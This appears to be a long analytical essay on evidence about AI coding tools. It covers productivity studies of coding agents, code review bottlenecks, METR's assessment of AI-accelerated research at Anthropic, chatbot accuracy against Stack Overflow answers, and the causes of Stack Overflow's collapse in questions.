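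Nobody randomly assigned the tools, so the researchers used staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March and another waits until December. Between February and November, code per engineer rises by 25% at the first firm and by 5% at the second. The second firm's 5% approximates the rise the first firm would have seen without agents, so the estimated effect of the agents is 20 percentage points. "Staggered" means that firms start at many different times, which lets the researchers make many such comparisons and average the results.

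| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant; more than 12% unlikely |
| All employees | No significant change | A fall of more than 2.9% unlikely |
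| Engineers | No significant change | A fall of more than 13.8% unlikely |

"Assistants" here means line completion and chat. The 5% rise in pull requests and the 26% from the company trials of Copilot measure different things. Chen and Stratton count a firm as treated once it adopts a tool, whether or not a particular engineer uses it. Their 5% is therefore closer to an effect of access, which was 3.9% in the first 29 weeks at Microsoft and 9.4% at Accenture. Their observational result agrees quite well with these randomized results.

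The researchers measured finished work using records from Jira, a program in which teams list bugs to fix and features to build. A team normally marks one of these issues as resolved once the code is running in the live product. Larger projects, called epics, group many issues together. Firms with agents wrote far more code but didn't resolve significantly more issues or epics.

The flat issue count would be misleading if each issue had become a bigger job. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no sign that the average was rising. This check is sensible, but it would probably miss an engineer who did the same job more thoroughly. The count could also have stayed flat because nobody wrote more issues. If product managers keep requesting the same number of features, engineers can't finish many more, however fast they code.

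The upper limit of 12% allows for a worthwhile gain. In a job that is 30% coding, making the coding 30% faster would raise finished work by only about 7%, which the data can't distinguish from no gain. The data are evidence, though, against the idea that writing 30% more code leads to 30% more finished software.

### Why the extra code got stuck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap after agents arrived mainly to code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. In their model of software production, AI affects both how much code people write and how good it is when it reaches a reviewer. Worse drafts take up more of reviewers' time even if the number of drafts doesn't rise.

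Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed about the same size. It also retells an interview with a junior engineer on a project where only one person, a senior colleague, was allowed to approve changes. That colleague could look at the junior's work about once a week.

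If the drafts are the problem, hiring more reviewers won't improve them, and better testing before review might help more. But as the article points out, some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would have slowed reviews of all code. Comparing how reviewers in the same firm treated code written with and without an agent would help separate these explanations, though not conclusively, since engineers may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves.

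In a smaller study of 669 developers in 103 repositories, Awan (2026) found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so a before-and-after comparison alone would have wrongly suggested that agents caused the change. Developers exposed to agents did write pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer, and their testing improved slightly.

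Awan's result conflicts with the slower reviews at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. A company whose paying customers depend on the product may check doubtful code more carefully, while a project with less at stake lets it through, but this is only a guess. Since the two studies used different data and comparison groups, it would be unwise to assume that agents slow review everywhere.

### What this design has to assume

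Chen and Stratton's method assumes that, without AI, firms that adopted early would have followed the same trend as firms that adopted late or never. A randomized trial doesn't need this assumption, because random assignment doesn't depend on a firm's plans. A growing company might buy agents just as it starts a big new product, when its engineers would have written more code anyway, and this would make the agents look more useful than they are. A company struggling with a backlog of old bugs might also buy agents, which would make them look less useful than they are.

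The researchers respond that buying software is slow and unpredictable. A firm has to gather information, get approval from its lawyers and security staff, and often run a small pilot. These steps take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. This argument is fairly convincing for two firms that adopted a few months apart, but less so for an early adopter and a firm that still hasn't adopted, since firms that hold out may differ in many ways.

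The comparison firms may also have been using AI. Jellyfish records the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so an engineer who pasted code into a chatbot on a personal account could count as working without a tool. This would make the estimated effects too small. The participating firms pay for software that monitors their engineers, and other firms may manage code review quite differently.

These weaknesses matter more for the individual figures than for the gap between them. If fast-growing firms adopted agents first, both their code and their finished work should have outpaced other firms', so their early adoption can't easily explain why only the code did. A bias would have to affect the later stages separately to produce the gap, as stricter approval rules would.

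The employment results are less informative than they look. A fall of more than 2.9% in total staff is unlikely, but most employees aren't engineers, and the estimate for engineers is consistent with a fall of about one in seven. The data also end only about a year after agents came into wide use, and a firm that expects to need fewer engineers may take longer than that to cut their number.

### From code to releases, and from releases to users

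Demirer, Musolff and Yang also followed code through to release and found that the gain shrank at each stage. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports their main figures. Coding activity was up to 180% higher with AI tools when the effects of successive tools were added together. Developers who used AI produced 50% more projects and 30% more releases than those who didn't.

They did 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or about 2.2 times as much coding per release. Some of the extra coding may have gone into larger or better releases, which a count of releases would not show, and some may have produced code that never shipped. The researchers attribute the gap to the human steps that come after the code is written, and expect AI to take over more of those steps as it improves.

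All three figures compare people who used AI with people who didn't, so they could be too high if more productive developers took up the tools sooner. If these developers would have been 20% more productive at every stage anyway, the three gains would shrink to 133%, 25% and 8%, but they would still fall from one stage to the next. That decline is therefore better supported than the 180% figure.

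The study also found that AI led to more releases in popular app stores, but not to a corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews. People have limited time for apps, so a new one may gain users mainly by drawing them away from others. A firm could therefore benefit from releasing more apps while customers as a whole gain little. Alternatively, the apps that are easiest to build with AI may be the ones fewest people want.

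However, downloads are a poor measure of value for much other software. If an accounting department builds itself a tool that saves an hour a day, download counts won't reflect that benefit.

### A randomized trial outside software

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomized trial that tracked both new research projects and papers. In March 2026 the company recruited researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and randomly gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code. It surveyed them and a control group over the following six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but didn't submit or post more papers.

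Quantitative social scientists write code to clean data and run statistical analyses. The group given Claude Code was more likely than the control group to use AI for cleaning data (34% compared with 25%), running analyses (42% compared with 35%), and checking whether results held up under other methods (39% compared with 28%). These gaps are modest, partly because the control group could use AI too. The trial measured the effect of offering one agent to people who already had chatbots and could buy an agent themselves.

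Anthropic sells Claude Code, but it didn't report an increase in papers, which would have been the most commercially useful result. A greater concern is that "starting a project" is an imprecise unit of measurement. A researcher with a new agent might try out an idea in an afternoon and call it a project, when without the agent the same idea would have stayed in a notebook.

In Anthropic's earlier survey, *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), researchers who had already chosen to use agents reported starting about 10% more empirical projects and posting about 75% more working papers than others in the same field and career stage. The company warned that these early adopters might simply be more productive people. The trial found a similar difference in projects but not the large difference in papers. Selection effects are an obvious explanation, but the early adopters had also chosen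 to keep using agents, and some may have had longer to finish their work.

The lack of extra papers doesn't mean that the new projects failed. Six months is a short time for a paper, which can take years to get from the first analysis to a journal. The survey's figures also imply that researchers without agents posted roughly 0.7 working papers in six months. A 14% rise would be about one extra paper for every ten researchers, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

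The trial matters to a software company mainly because it used random assignment and also showed a gain at the start of the work but none, so far, at the end. It can't show that code review is the obstacle, because social scientists can post a working paper without a colleague approving the code, and they spend much of their remaining time on writing, theory and arguing with coauthors. If a gap between starting and finishing persists among them, the cause must be broader than a shortage of reviewers. The size of the effect shouldn't carry over to software teams at all, since the people, the product and the share of time spent coding are different.

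### Research speed inside Anthropic

AI companies are a useful extreme case, because their staff have the newest tools and use them heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

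*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes what limits the benefit. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even nontechnical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which was new work.

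METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much faster the company's research was moving as a result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, then compared the company's recent progress with its own past. The assessment is not a trial and has no control group.

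The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was a score combining many tests of AI ability, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

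The interval understates the uncertainty because the estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

The pace could also have risen because the company hired better researchers or had a lucky year. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the explanation, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, while the amount of code grew to eight times what it was. The two figures have different starting dates and units, so their ratio means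 little. But they fit the pattern at other firms, where a large increase in code came with a smaller gain in what the code was meant to achieve.

Even if human attention is scarce at Anthropic, it may not put a fixed limit on output. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. A company can move people to the steps where they are needed, as in the example of the team with one reviewer, and agents can take over some of those steps.

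Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how well extra code turns into better models. METR took no payment and was free to say that the redactions mattered, which is some reason to trust its judgment. By contrast, the data behind the 19% slowdown are public, and critics have reanalyzed them.

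## Whether a chatbot does the work of a community answer

Programmers who got stuck used to look for an answer on a community site such as Stack Overflow, and many now ask a chatbot instead. According to *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of coding assistants, "searching for answers" was the most common use of AI in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers. In the productivity trials, the control groups could use Stack Overflow and often finished later than the people with AI. This does not show that chatbots now do the community's job, because that conclusion combines several claims, none of which the trials tested directly.

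### Three claims in one

"Chatbots substitute for community help" can mean any of the following:

- Programmers consult the community less when they have a chatbot.
- A chatbot solves the same problems as well as the community does.
- Programmers no longer need the community at all.

People may consult the community less even if the chatbot is worse at solving their problems. Suppose a programmer has 20 questions a month. Stack Overflow would settle 16 of them at 15 minutes each, and a chatbot settles 14 at two minutes each. It makes sense to ask the chatbot first and take only the six unsettled questions to Stack Overflow. Visits to Stack Overflow then fall by 70%, although the chatbot solves fewer problems. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* that people may also switch to avoid the embarrassment of asking in public and the risk of a rude reply.

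Even if a chatbot matched the community on every question asked so far, programmers could still need the community for new ones. Suppose a new version of a library comes out tomorrow with a bug that crashes programs on older phones. A chatbot that learned everything it knows from community posts can't explain the crash until somebody has run into it, found the cause and written it down.

Even a chatbot that answers as well as a community site won't always reduce visits to the site. For example, a bank might forbid its staff to paste code into a chatbot.

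Programmers also ask chatbots questions that the community never handled. *RubberDuckBench* describes typical Stack Overflow questions as general ones about a programming language, which don't require deep reasoning about a particular project's code. An assistant can answer questions about one line in a company's private files, so a programmer who asks it 50 such questions hasn't skipped 50 visits to Stack Overflow.

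### What the control groups can show

The argument from the trials runs roughly like this:

1. Programmers with AI got more done than programmers without it.
2. The programmers without AI could use search engines and community sites.
3. Therefore AI does the community's job better than the community does.
4. Therefore programmers with AI don't need the community.

Programmers with AI got more done in several trials, but not in the 2025 trial of experienced developers. The description of the control groups is right for both that trial and the HTTP-server trial.

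The next step of the argument fails because the people with AI could also use the community sites. A gain shows that adding AI to those sites and other sources helped, but it doesn't show that AI would work better than them if people had to choose.

A productivity gain also doesn't show which part of the work AI replaced. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes by hand, with 30 spent looking things up, 50 writing code and 20 testing it. One assistant completes lines and cuts the writing time to 30 minutes. Another answers questions and cuts the lookup time to 10 minutes. Both save 20%, so their results would look the same in a trial that records only total time, although only the second assistant has taken over anything the community did. Most of the randomized evidence comes from line completion, which is more like the first.

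Screen recordings from the 2025 trial provide a little evidence. Developers spent a smaller share of their time reading and searching for information when they could use AI. But that category covers much more than community answers, and developers who search less may not have found equally good information elsewhere.

Showing that AI does the job better also wouldn't show that programmers can do without the community. AI could be better on average and still leave some problems that only the community solves, like the six leftover questions in the earlier example.

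### An experiment with four groups

None of the main trials randomly assigned access to the community itself. An experiment that did would need four groups: one with neither AI nor community sites, one with community sites only, one with AI only, and one with both. Everyone could keep the official documentation. The key quantity is the interaction, which measures how much the benefit of AI changes when people also have the community:

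interaction = (both − community only) − (AI only − neither)

If the outcome is the number of problems solved, a negative interaction means AI and the community are substitutes, because each adds less when people already have the other. A positive interaction means they are complements, as they would be if people used Stack Overflow to check a chatbot's answers. The table shows four invented results, in problems solved out of 100.

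| Relationship | Neither | Community only | AI only | Both | Interaction | What the community adds for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitutes | 40 | 60 | 75 | 75 | −20 | 0 |
| Partial substitutes | 40 | 60 | 65 | 75 | −10 | 10 |
| Independent | 40 | 60 | 55 | 75 | 0 | 20 |
| Complements | 40 | 60 | 45 | 75 | +10 | 30 |

The existing trials compare the "community only" and "both" columns, which are the same in every row, so such a trial would find that AI users solved 15 more problems whichever row was true. In the row for partial substitutes, the interaction is negative, but AI users still solve 10 more problems if they can visit the community, so a negative interaction isn't enough to make the community dispensable.

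Researchers would have to choose in advance whether to measure time saved in minutes or as a percentage. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes with neither source, 80 with the community, 50 with AI and 40 with both. AI saves 50 minutes without the community and 40 with it, so in minutes the two look like substitutes. But AI halves the time in both cases, so in percentage terms they are independent.

The experiment would also have to be large. With the same number of people, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a comparison between two halves of the sample, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about four times as many people as detecting the main effect itself.

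Researchers who block the community sites would also have to stop the chatbot from reading them, since it may search the web and open a Stack Overflow page on the user's behalf. They can't easily remove what the model learned from the site during training. The "AI only" group would therefore show whether programmers still need to visit the community, but not whether the chatbot could have become as good without learning from it.

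### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, ran two of the four groups. They gave 44 computer science students one task each and an hour to do it, with only ChatGPT or only Stack Overflow for help. They assigned the tasks by skill, then randomly split the students on each task between the two tools.

| Task | People (ChatGPT, Stack Overflow) | Average score with ChatGPT | Average score with Stack Overflow |
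|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: matching strings | 5, 5 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Algorithm: longest subsequence | 5, 4 | 15.8 | 0.0 |
| Algorithm: counting primes | 3, 3 | 28.3 | 15.0 |
| Library: extracting text from images | 3, 3 | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| Debugging: largest rectangle | 4, 3 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| Debugging: wine classifier | 3, 3 | 61.7 | 78.3 |

ChatGPT users did better on the algorithm and library tasks, and Stack Overflow users did better on debugging. Liu and colleagues call some of these differences significant but don't report a statistical test. The participants' individual scores are enough for a rough test. On the first two algorithm tasks, nine people scored above zero, and all nine had ChatGPT. If the tools were equally good, random assignment would put all nine in the ChatGPT group only about once in 5,000 times.

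The debugging result is much weaker. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the two groups' averages, 66 and 84, about 30% of the time. One of the four ChatGPT users on the rectangle task scored zero, and the other three averaged 93, slightly above the Stack Overflow group. The library result is no stronger, since a Stack Overflow user got the highest score on that task.

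The times are also less clear-cut than the paper's summary, which puts ChatGPT users ahead throughout on the algorithm tasks. They reached their first passing test sooner on average. But on the prime-counting task they submitted their final code about ten minutes later than the Stack Overflow group, partly because one Stack Overflow user stopped after 25 minutes.

The algorithm tasks suited ChatGPT because they were exercises from public programming sites, and the model may have seen solutions to them in training. An hour is also a short time to post a question and get a reply, so the experiment mostly tested Stack Overflow as an archive. One participant complained of finding only answers to problems already solved. That is a fair criticism of the archive, but the community can also answer new questions.

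Each participant had exactly one of the two tools, so the experiment can't show whether they are substitutes or complements. The zeros in the Stack Overflow group might mean that the site didn't help on those tasks, but showing that would have required a group with neither tool.

*Understanding Help-Seeking Behavior of Students Using LLMs vs. Web Search* (2024) describes a randomized study of 39 students writing queries in SQL, a language for retrieving data from databases. They used web search, standard ChatGPT or a version their instructor had adapted for the course. Students had more than twice as many interactions with the adapted chatbot as with either of the other tools. They may have been more engaged, or the chatbot may have taken longer to get to the point, so the count is weak evidence of which tool solved their problems better.

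In Weber and colleagues' trial, people worked faster with an assistant than with only a web browser. But a browser gives access to documentation and tutorials as well as community sites, so the trial doesn't compare the assistant with community answers alone.

In *Comparing the Utility, Preference, and Performance of Course Material Search Functionality* (2024), participants answered questions about a web development course using a search bar and a chatbot, some starting with each. The chatbot looked up passages in a collection of texts before answering. This kind of study can show whether people find information more easily by chatting than by searching, but not whether a chatbot can replace other programmers' answers.

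### How often ChatGPT was wrong

Kabir and colleagues pasted 517 already answered Stack Overflow questions into the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked each sentence of the replies against the accepted answers, which the askers had marked as having helped, and against other sources such as official documentation.

The study found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information. An answer counted as correct only if it had no factual, conceptual, coding or terminological errors, so some of the 52% may still have been useful. The most common errors were conceptual, such as misunderstanding the question. Code in the answers rarely had syntax errors, but often used the wrong logic or called functions that didn't exist.

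ChatGPT did better on questions where it had probably seen more relevant material in training. It erred on 45% of the most-viewed questions and 58% of the least-viewed ones. It also erred on 47% of questions from before its release and 58% of later ones.

The researchers then showed 12 programmers, most of them students, pairs of answers to the same question, one from ChatGPT and one from Stack Overflow, without saying which was which. Participants could run code and read documentation, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT about it. They failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. Many said the clear, thorough explanations had convinced them.

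With so few people, the true rate could easily be a dozen points higher or lower. Participants got through about five questions in 20 minutes, which left roughly two minutes per answer. A programmer with a real problem would often discover a wrong answer when the code didn't work, though running it wouldn't expose every mistaken explanation.

Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. This is weaker evidence that they were drawn to errors than it seems, because five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, so choosing at random would have given about 63%.

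These results cover only an early model's first replies, with no follow-up questions. Kabir and colleagues also gave GPT-4, a stronger model at the time, 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly, and it answered 6 correctly. If GPT-4 corrected the same share of all GPT-3.5's wrong answers and also answered correctly every question GPT-3.5 had got right, about 63% of its answers would be correct.

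### Errors in community answers

Kabir and colleagues didn't measure how often the accepted answers were wrong, so the 52% can't be compared with an error rate for human answers. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) argues that Stack Overflow's answers are more trustworthy than a chatbot's because members review and vote on them. Voting probably removes many mistakes, but the same paper cites a finding that 66% of users had problems with answers they reused, such as bugs or code that didn't fit their own.

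Answers also go out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that users updated only 20.5% of the answers that someone had pointed out as obsolete. More than half of the obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted.

The accepted answer isn't always the best one, either. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human judges who saw only the text of the questions and answers picked the accepted answer as best about two thirds of the time. The judges may sometimes have been wrong, since they couldn't try out the solutions as the person asking could. Still, a benchmark that treats the accepted answer as the standard will sometimes mark down a chatbot for giving a better one.

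Such benchmarks also favor the community because they include only questions with an answer the asker accepted. A chatbot's score therefore doesn't reflect its ability to solve problems that got no reply on Stack Overflow, even though such solutions are very useful to the people who need them.

Counting correct answers also leaves out some of the community's work. Kabir and colleagues observed that human answers warned about a solution's side effects more often than ChatGPT's did, and a programmer may need that warning as much as the code.

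### Newer models and newer questions

Models improved quickly after GPT-3.5. In *StackEval*, Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) put questions from Stack Overflow and related sites to 24 models. An answer was acceptable if it would let the user carry on without further help, even if it contained errors. The older questions date from January 2018 to September 2023. The leaderboard page for the newer ones, ProLLM's *StackUnseen* (2024), lists 194 questions from March to May 2024.

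| Model | Acceptable answers, older questions | Acceptable answers, newer questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 74.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.5% | 76.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.5% | 83.0% |

GPT-3.5's score on older questions is close to the 48% of answers that Kabir and colleagues found to be error-free, though the standards differ. By late 2024, the best model gave acceptable answers to nearly all the older questions, so the 52% error rate does not describe chatbots in general. Even o1-preview is two years old, and it answered in one attempt without running code. Current assistants are much stronger and can test a fix before suggesting it.

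The scores are approximate because another language model graded the answers, using the accepted answer as a guide, and the best grader's grades differed from those of human experts on about one answer in six. This matters less for comparing the models, because the gaps between them are large.

Every model did worse on the newer questions, but GPT-3.5 dropped 32 percentage points and o1-preview only 12.5. The models may have seen many of the older questions and their answers in training. Or the newer questions may have been harder, either because they involved recent software or because people had started taking easy questions to chatbots. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

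Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, found direct signs that models had memorized community answers. They collected 1,318 Stack Overflow questions about 134 open-source Java projects and tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 482 of them. The models scored about 58%, and the high scores often came from repeating Stack Overflow answers word for word. The models did worse on questions posted after their training data ended.

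For a programmer with a common problem, it makes no difference whether the chatbot worked out the answer or reproduced it from its training data. The difference matters a great deal, however, to whether programmers could do without the community. If a chatbot can solve a problem only because someone once explained it on Stack Overflow, the programmer no longer has to visit the site, but the chatbot still depends on someone having written the answer.

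A chatbot might not need that person if it can find the answer in the software itself. Alebachew and colleagues tested part of this idea by letting the models retrieve a project's files and a map of how its parts depend on one another. Accuracy rose modestly, to about 64%. But the models were from 2024, and reading code is only part of how a programmer tracks down a new bug. A coding agent can also reproduce the crash, try a fix and test it.

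A harder test uses questions that nobody in the community has solved. Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions* describes a set of 500 from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, with people checking the answers that models propose. A model can't pass by repeating an accepted answer, because there isn't one. Only 52 of the questions are about technology, though, and they are deliberately hard. In everyday work, programmers face the same problem when a new release has a bug that nobody has posted about yet. Researchers could test this case by giving an agent the code and documentation on release day, then comparing its answers with the ones programmers post over the following months.

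## What the decline of Stack Overflow shows

Programmers have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. They posted 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. Tests of chatbot answers can show whether programmers could manage without the community, but not how many have stopped asking it. The figures come from the site's public database, as reported in KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

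The database leaves out deleted questions. Old questions have had more time to be deleted than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than the counts show. Recent counts also change between checks. In August, PPC Land (2026) reported 1,442 questions for July, but by late October the database showed 1,175.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The site was losing questions years before anyone could ask a chatbot instead. The table uses PPC Land's annual totals.

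| Year | New questions | Average change per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −7% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −1% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

The early decline has several explanations. Newcomers had long complained about hostile moderation, and PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users ran into an obstacle such as being closed, getting no response or receiving a negative score without explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* adds that from around 2020 programmers were joining Discord and Telegram groups, where asking questions was more relaxed.

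These causes can't easily explain the size of the decline after 2022. If questions had kept falling by 15% a year, the site would have received about 817,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. But this projection doesn't rule out that some other cause became stronger at about the same time. The decline may also reinforce itself, because people have less reason to ask questions on a site where fewer people answer.

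### Websites in place of a control group

Nobody randomly assigned ChatGPT to some websites, so researchers have to use another site or period to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose posts fall by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 6% on a comparison site. The estimated effect is 1 − 0.80 ÷ 0.94, a fall of about 15%. If the comparison site lost its 6% because its users had also turned to ChatGPT, the true effect is 20%. If Stack Overflow would have lost 14% even without ChatGPT, the true effect is about 7%. Random assignment would make both errors unlikely, but without it researchers have to argue that neither occurred.

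*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two are Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, and the Russian version of Stack Overflow, chosen because OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT in China or Russia. The other two are mathematics forums, chosen because early ChatGPT was bad at mathematics.

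They counted questions and answers together from January 2022 to May 2023. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow averaged 15% fewer posts than expected from the comparison sites. The gap grew as more people used ChatGPT, and by the end of April 2023 it had reached about 25%, the figure often quoted.

The published standard error implies an average fall of between 5% and 24%. For questions alone, the estimated fall is 10%, with an interval from about a 20% fall to a 1% rise, so the early evidence that people were asking less was weaker than the headline suggests.

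Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% estimate a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably reduced posting a little on the comparison sites too. Some Russian and Chinese programmers could reach it by using a VPN to hide their location. This argument is reasonable, but other errors could make the estimate too high. Stack Overflow banned posts written by ChatGPT five days after the chatbot's release. A ban that deters or removes posts lowers the count, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from ChatGPT's.

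AI-written answers may also have inflated activity on the comparison sites. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 170 other sites in Stack Overflow's network and tracked words that language models overuse. By the second quarter of 2023, use of these words was about 14% above its earlier trend, although many of the sites had announced their own bans. Liu couldn't observe who used AI, and the figure is for the whole network, not the two mathematics forums.

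Moderation changed again in May 2023, when moderators were told to stop relying on AI detectors, and many of them went on strike from June to August. The data of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues end just before the strike. They ended the comparison in May 2023 because good models were by then becoming available in Russia and China and were getting better at mathematics.

### Stack Overflow and Reddit

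Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics in the months around ChatGPT's release with the same topics in the same months a year earlier. Questions fell markedly. When they repeated the analysis on Reddit communities for developers interested in the same subjects, they found no decline.

They also estimated that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic, by comparing its traffic with that of a combination of other popular websites that had closely tracked it before the release. The traffic estimate matters because most people who use the site only read it, and a count of questions misses them.

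Burtch and colleagues suggest that social ties protected Reddit, since people go there for company as well as answers. That may be right, but some programmers could have moved from Stack Overflow to Reddit, which would hide a loss among Reddit's existing users. Reddit's posts also include news and arguments that people wouldn't take to a chatbot.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) is the most serious challenge to these estimates. It compares 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and computer problems, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The smallest decline that earlier work had reported on Reddit was 8.3%, and AI-written posts didn't increase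 enough to hide a fall of that size in human-written ones.

Ibrahim and Zaki then applied their method as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 66 earlier dates. They often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, although ChatGPT did not yet exist. An existing decline can look like an effect of ChatGPT. In one of their own results, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18.3% after the real release, a drop that would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tries, but these communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year.

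Ibrahim and Zaki argue that this kind of drift could have produced any of the published estimates, including the 25%. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for the first six months. They also list another team's estimate for Stack Overflow, which went from 2.6% in an early version of the paper to 14% in a later one.

The criticism is much less convincing as an explanation of Stack Overflow's whole decline. Ibrahim and Zaki measured drift between communities on Reddit, not between Stack Overflow and its comparison sites. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues got similar results when they allowed each site its own trend. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell by about 20,000, nearly three times as much as they had been falling in a whole year. The number of new questions kept falling after that, almost to zero.

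| Comparison | What it accounts for | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Russian and Chinese programming sites | Events that affect programmers everywhere | VPN use; the war in Ukraine and other local events |
| Mathematics forums | Changes across question-and-answer sites | Their users turning to ChatGPT too |
| Stack Overflow a year earlier | The time of year | A decline that was already speeding up |
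| A mixture of other websites | General changes in web traffic | Causes specific to Stack Overflow |
| Reddit hobby communities | Changes across Reddit | Hobby and advice communities already drifting apart |

Chatbots probably caused a large part of the fall in questions. How large a part is unclear, and nobody has a good comparison group for the years since 2023, when most of the fall happened.

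### Were the lost questions worth having?

Perhaps the site lost only redundant questions, such as how to reverse a list in Python, which users had already asked and answered.

Strict duplicates can't explain much of the decline, because they made up only about 3% of posts, according to an estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite. They also found that the share of questions with negative scores stayed flat, whereas it should have dropped if ChatGPT had mainly removed bad questions. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by first-time users fell by only 8%, compared with about 22% for people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and about 15% for the most active users.

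Burtch and colleagues seem to contradict this last result. They found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, which could mean that newcomers were leaving. But the two studies define a newcomer differently. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and first posted in 2023 is new in one study and a veteran in the other. Also, only one of the studies counts answers. Burtch and colleagues also found that questions used more long words, which they take as a sign that simple questions were disappearing.

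In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. The share rated basic fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share rated advanced rose from 15% to 53.8%.

Advanced questions can make up a larger share of the total and still fall in number. By December 2025 the site was getting about 4 questions for every 100 in November 2022. If Python followed the rest of the site, advanced questions fell from about 15 to 2 on that scale, a drop of more than 85%, while basic ones fell from 33 to 0.3. Han and colleagues measure the fall in questions against the site's earlier downward trend, and put it at about 80% across 30 programming languages. On that basis, advanced questions are down by only about a fifth to a quarter. By either measure, basic questions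 have nearly vanished, and advanced ones haven't increased to make up for them.

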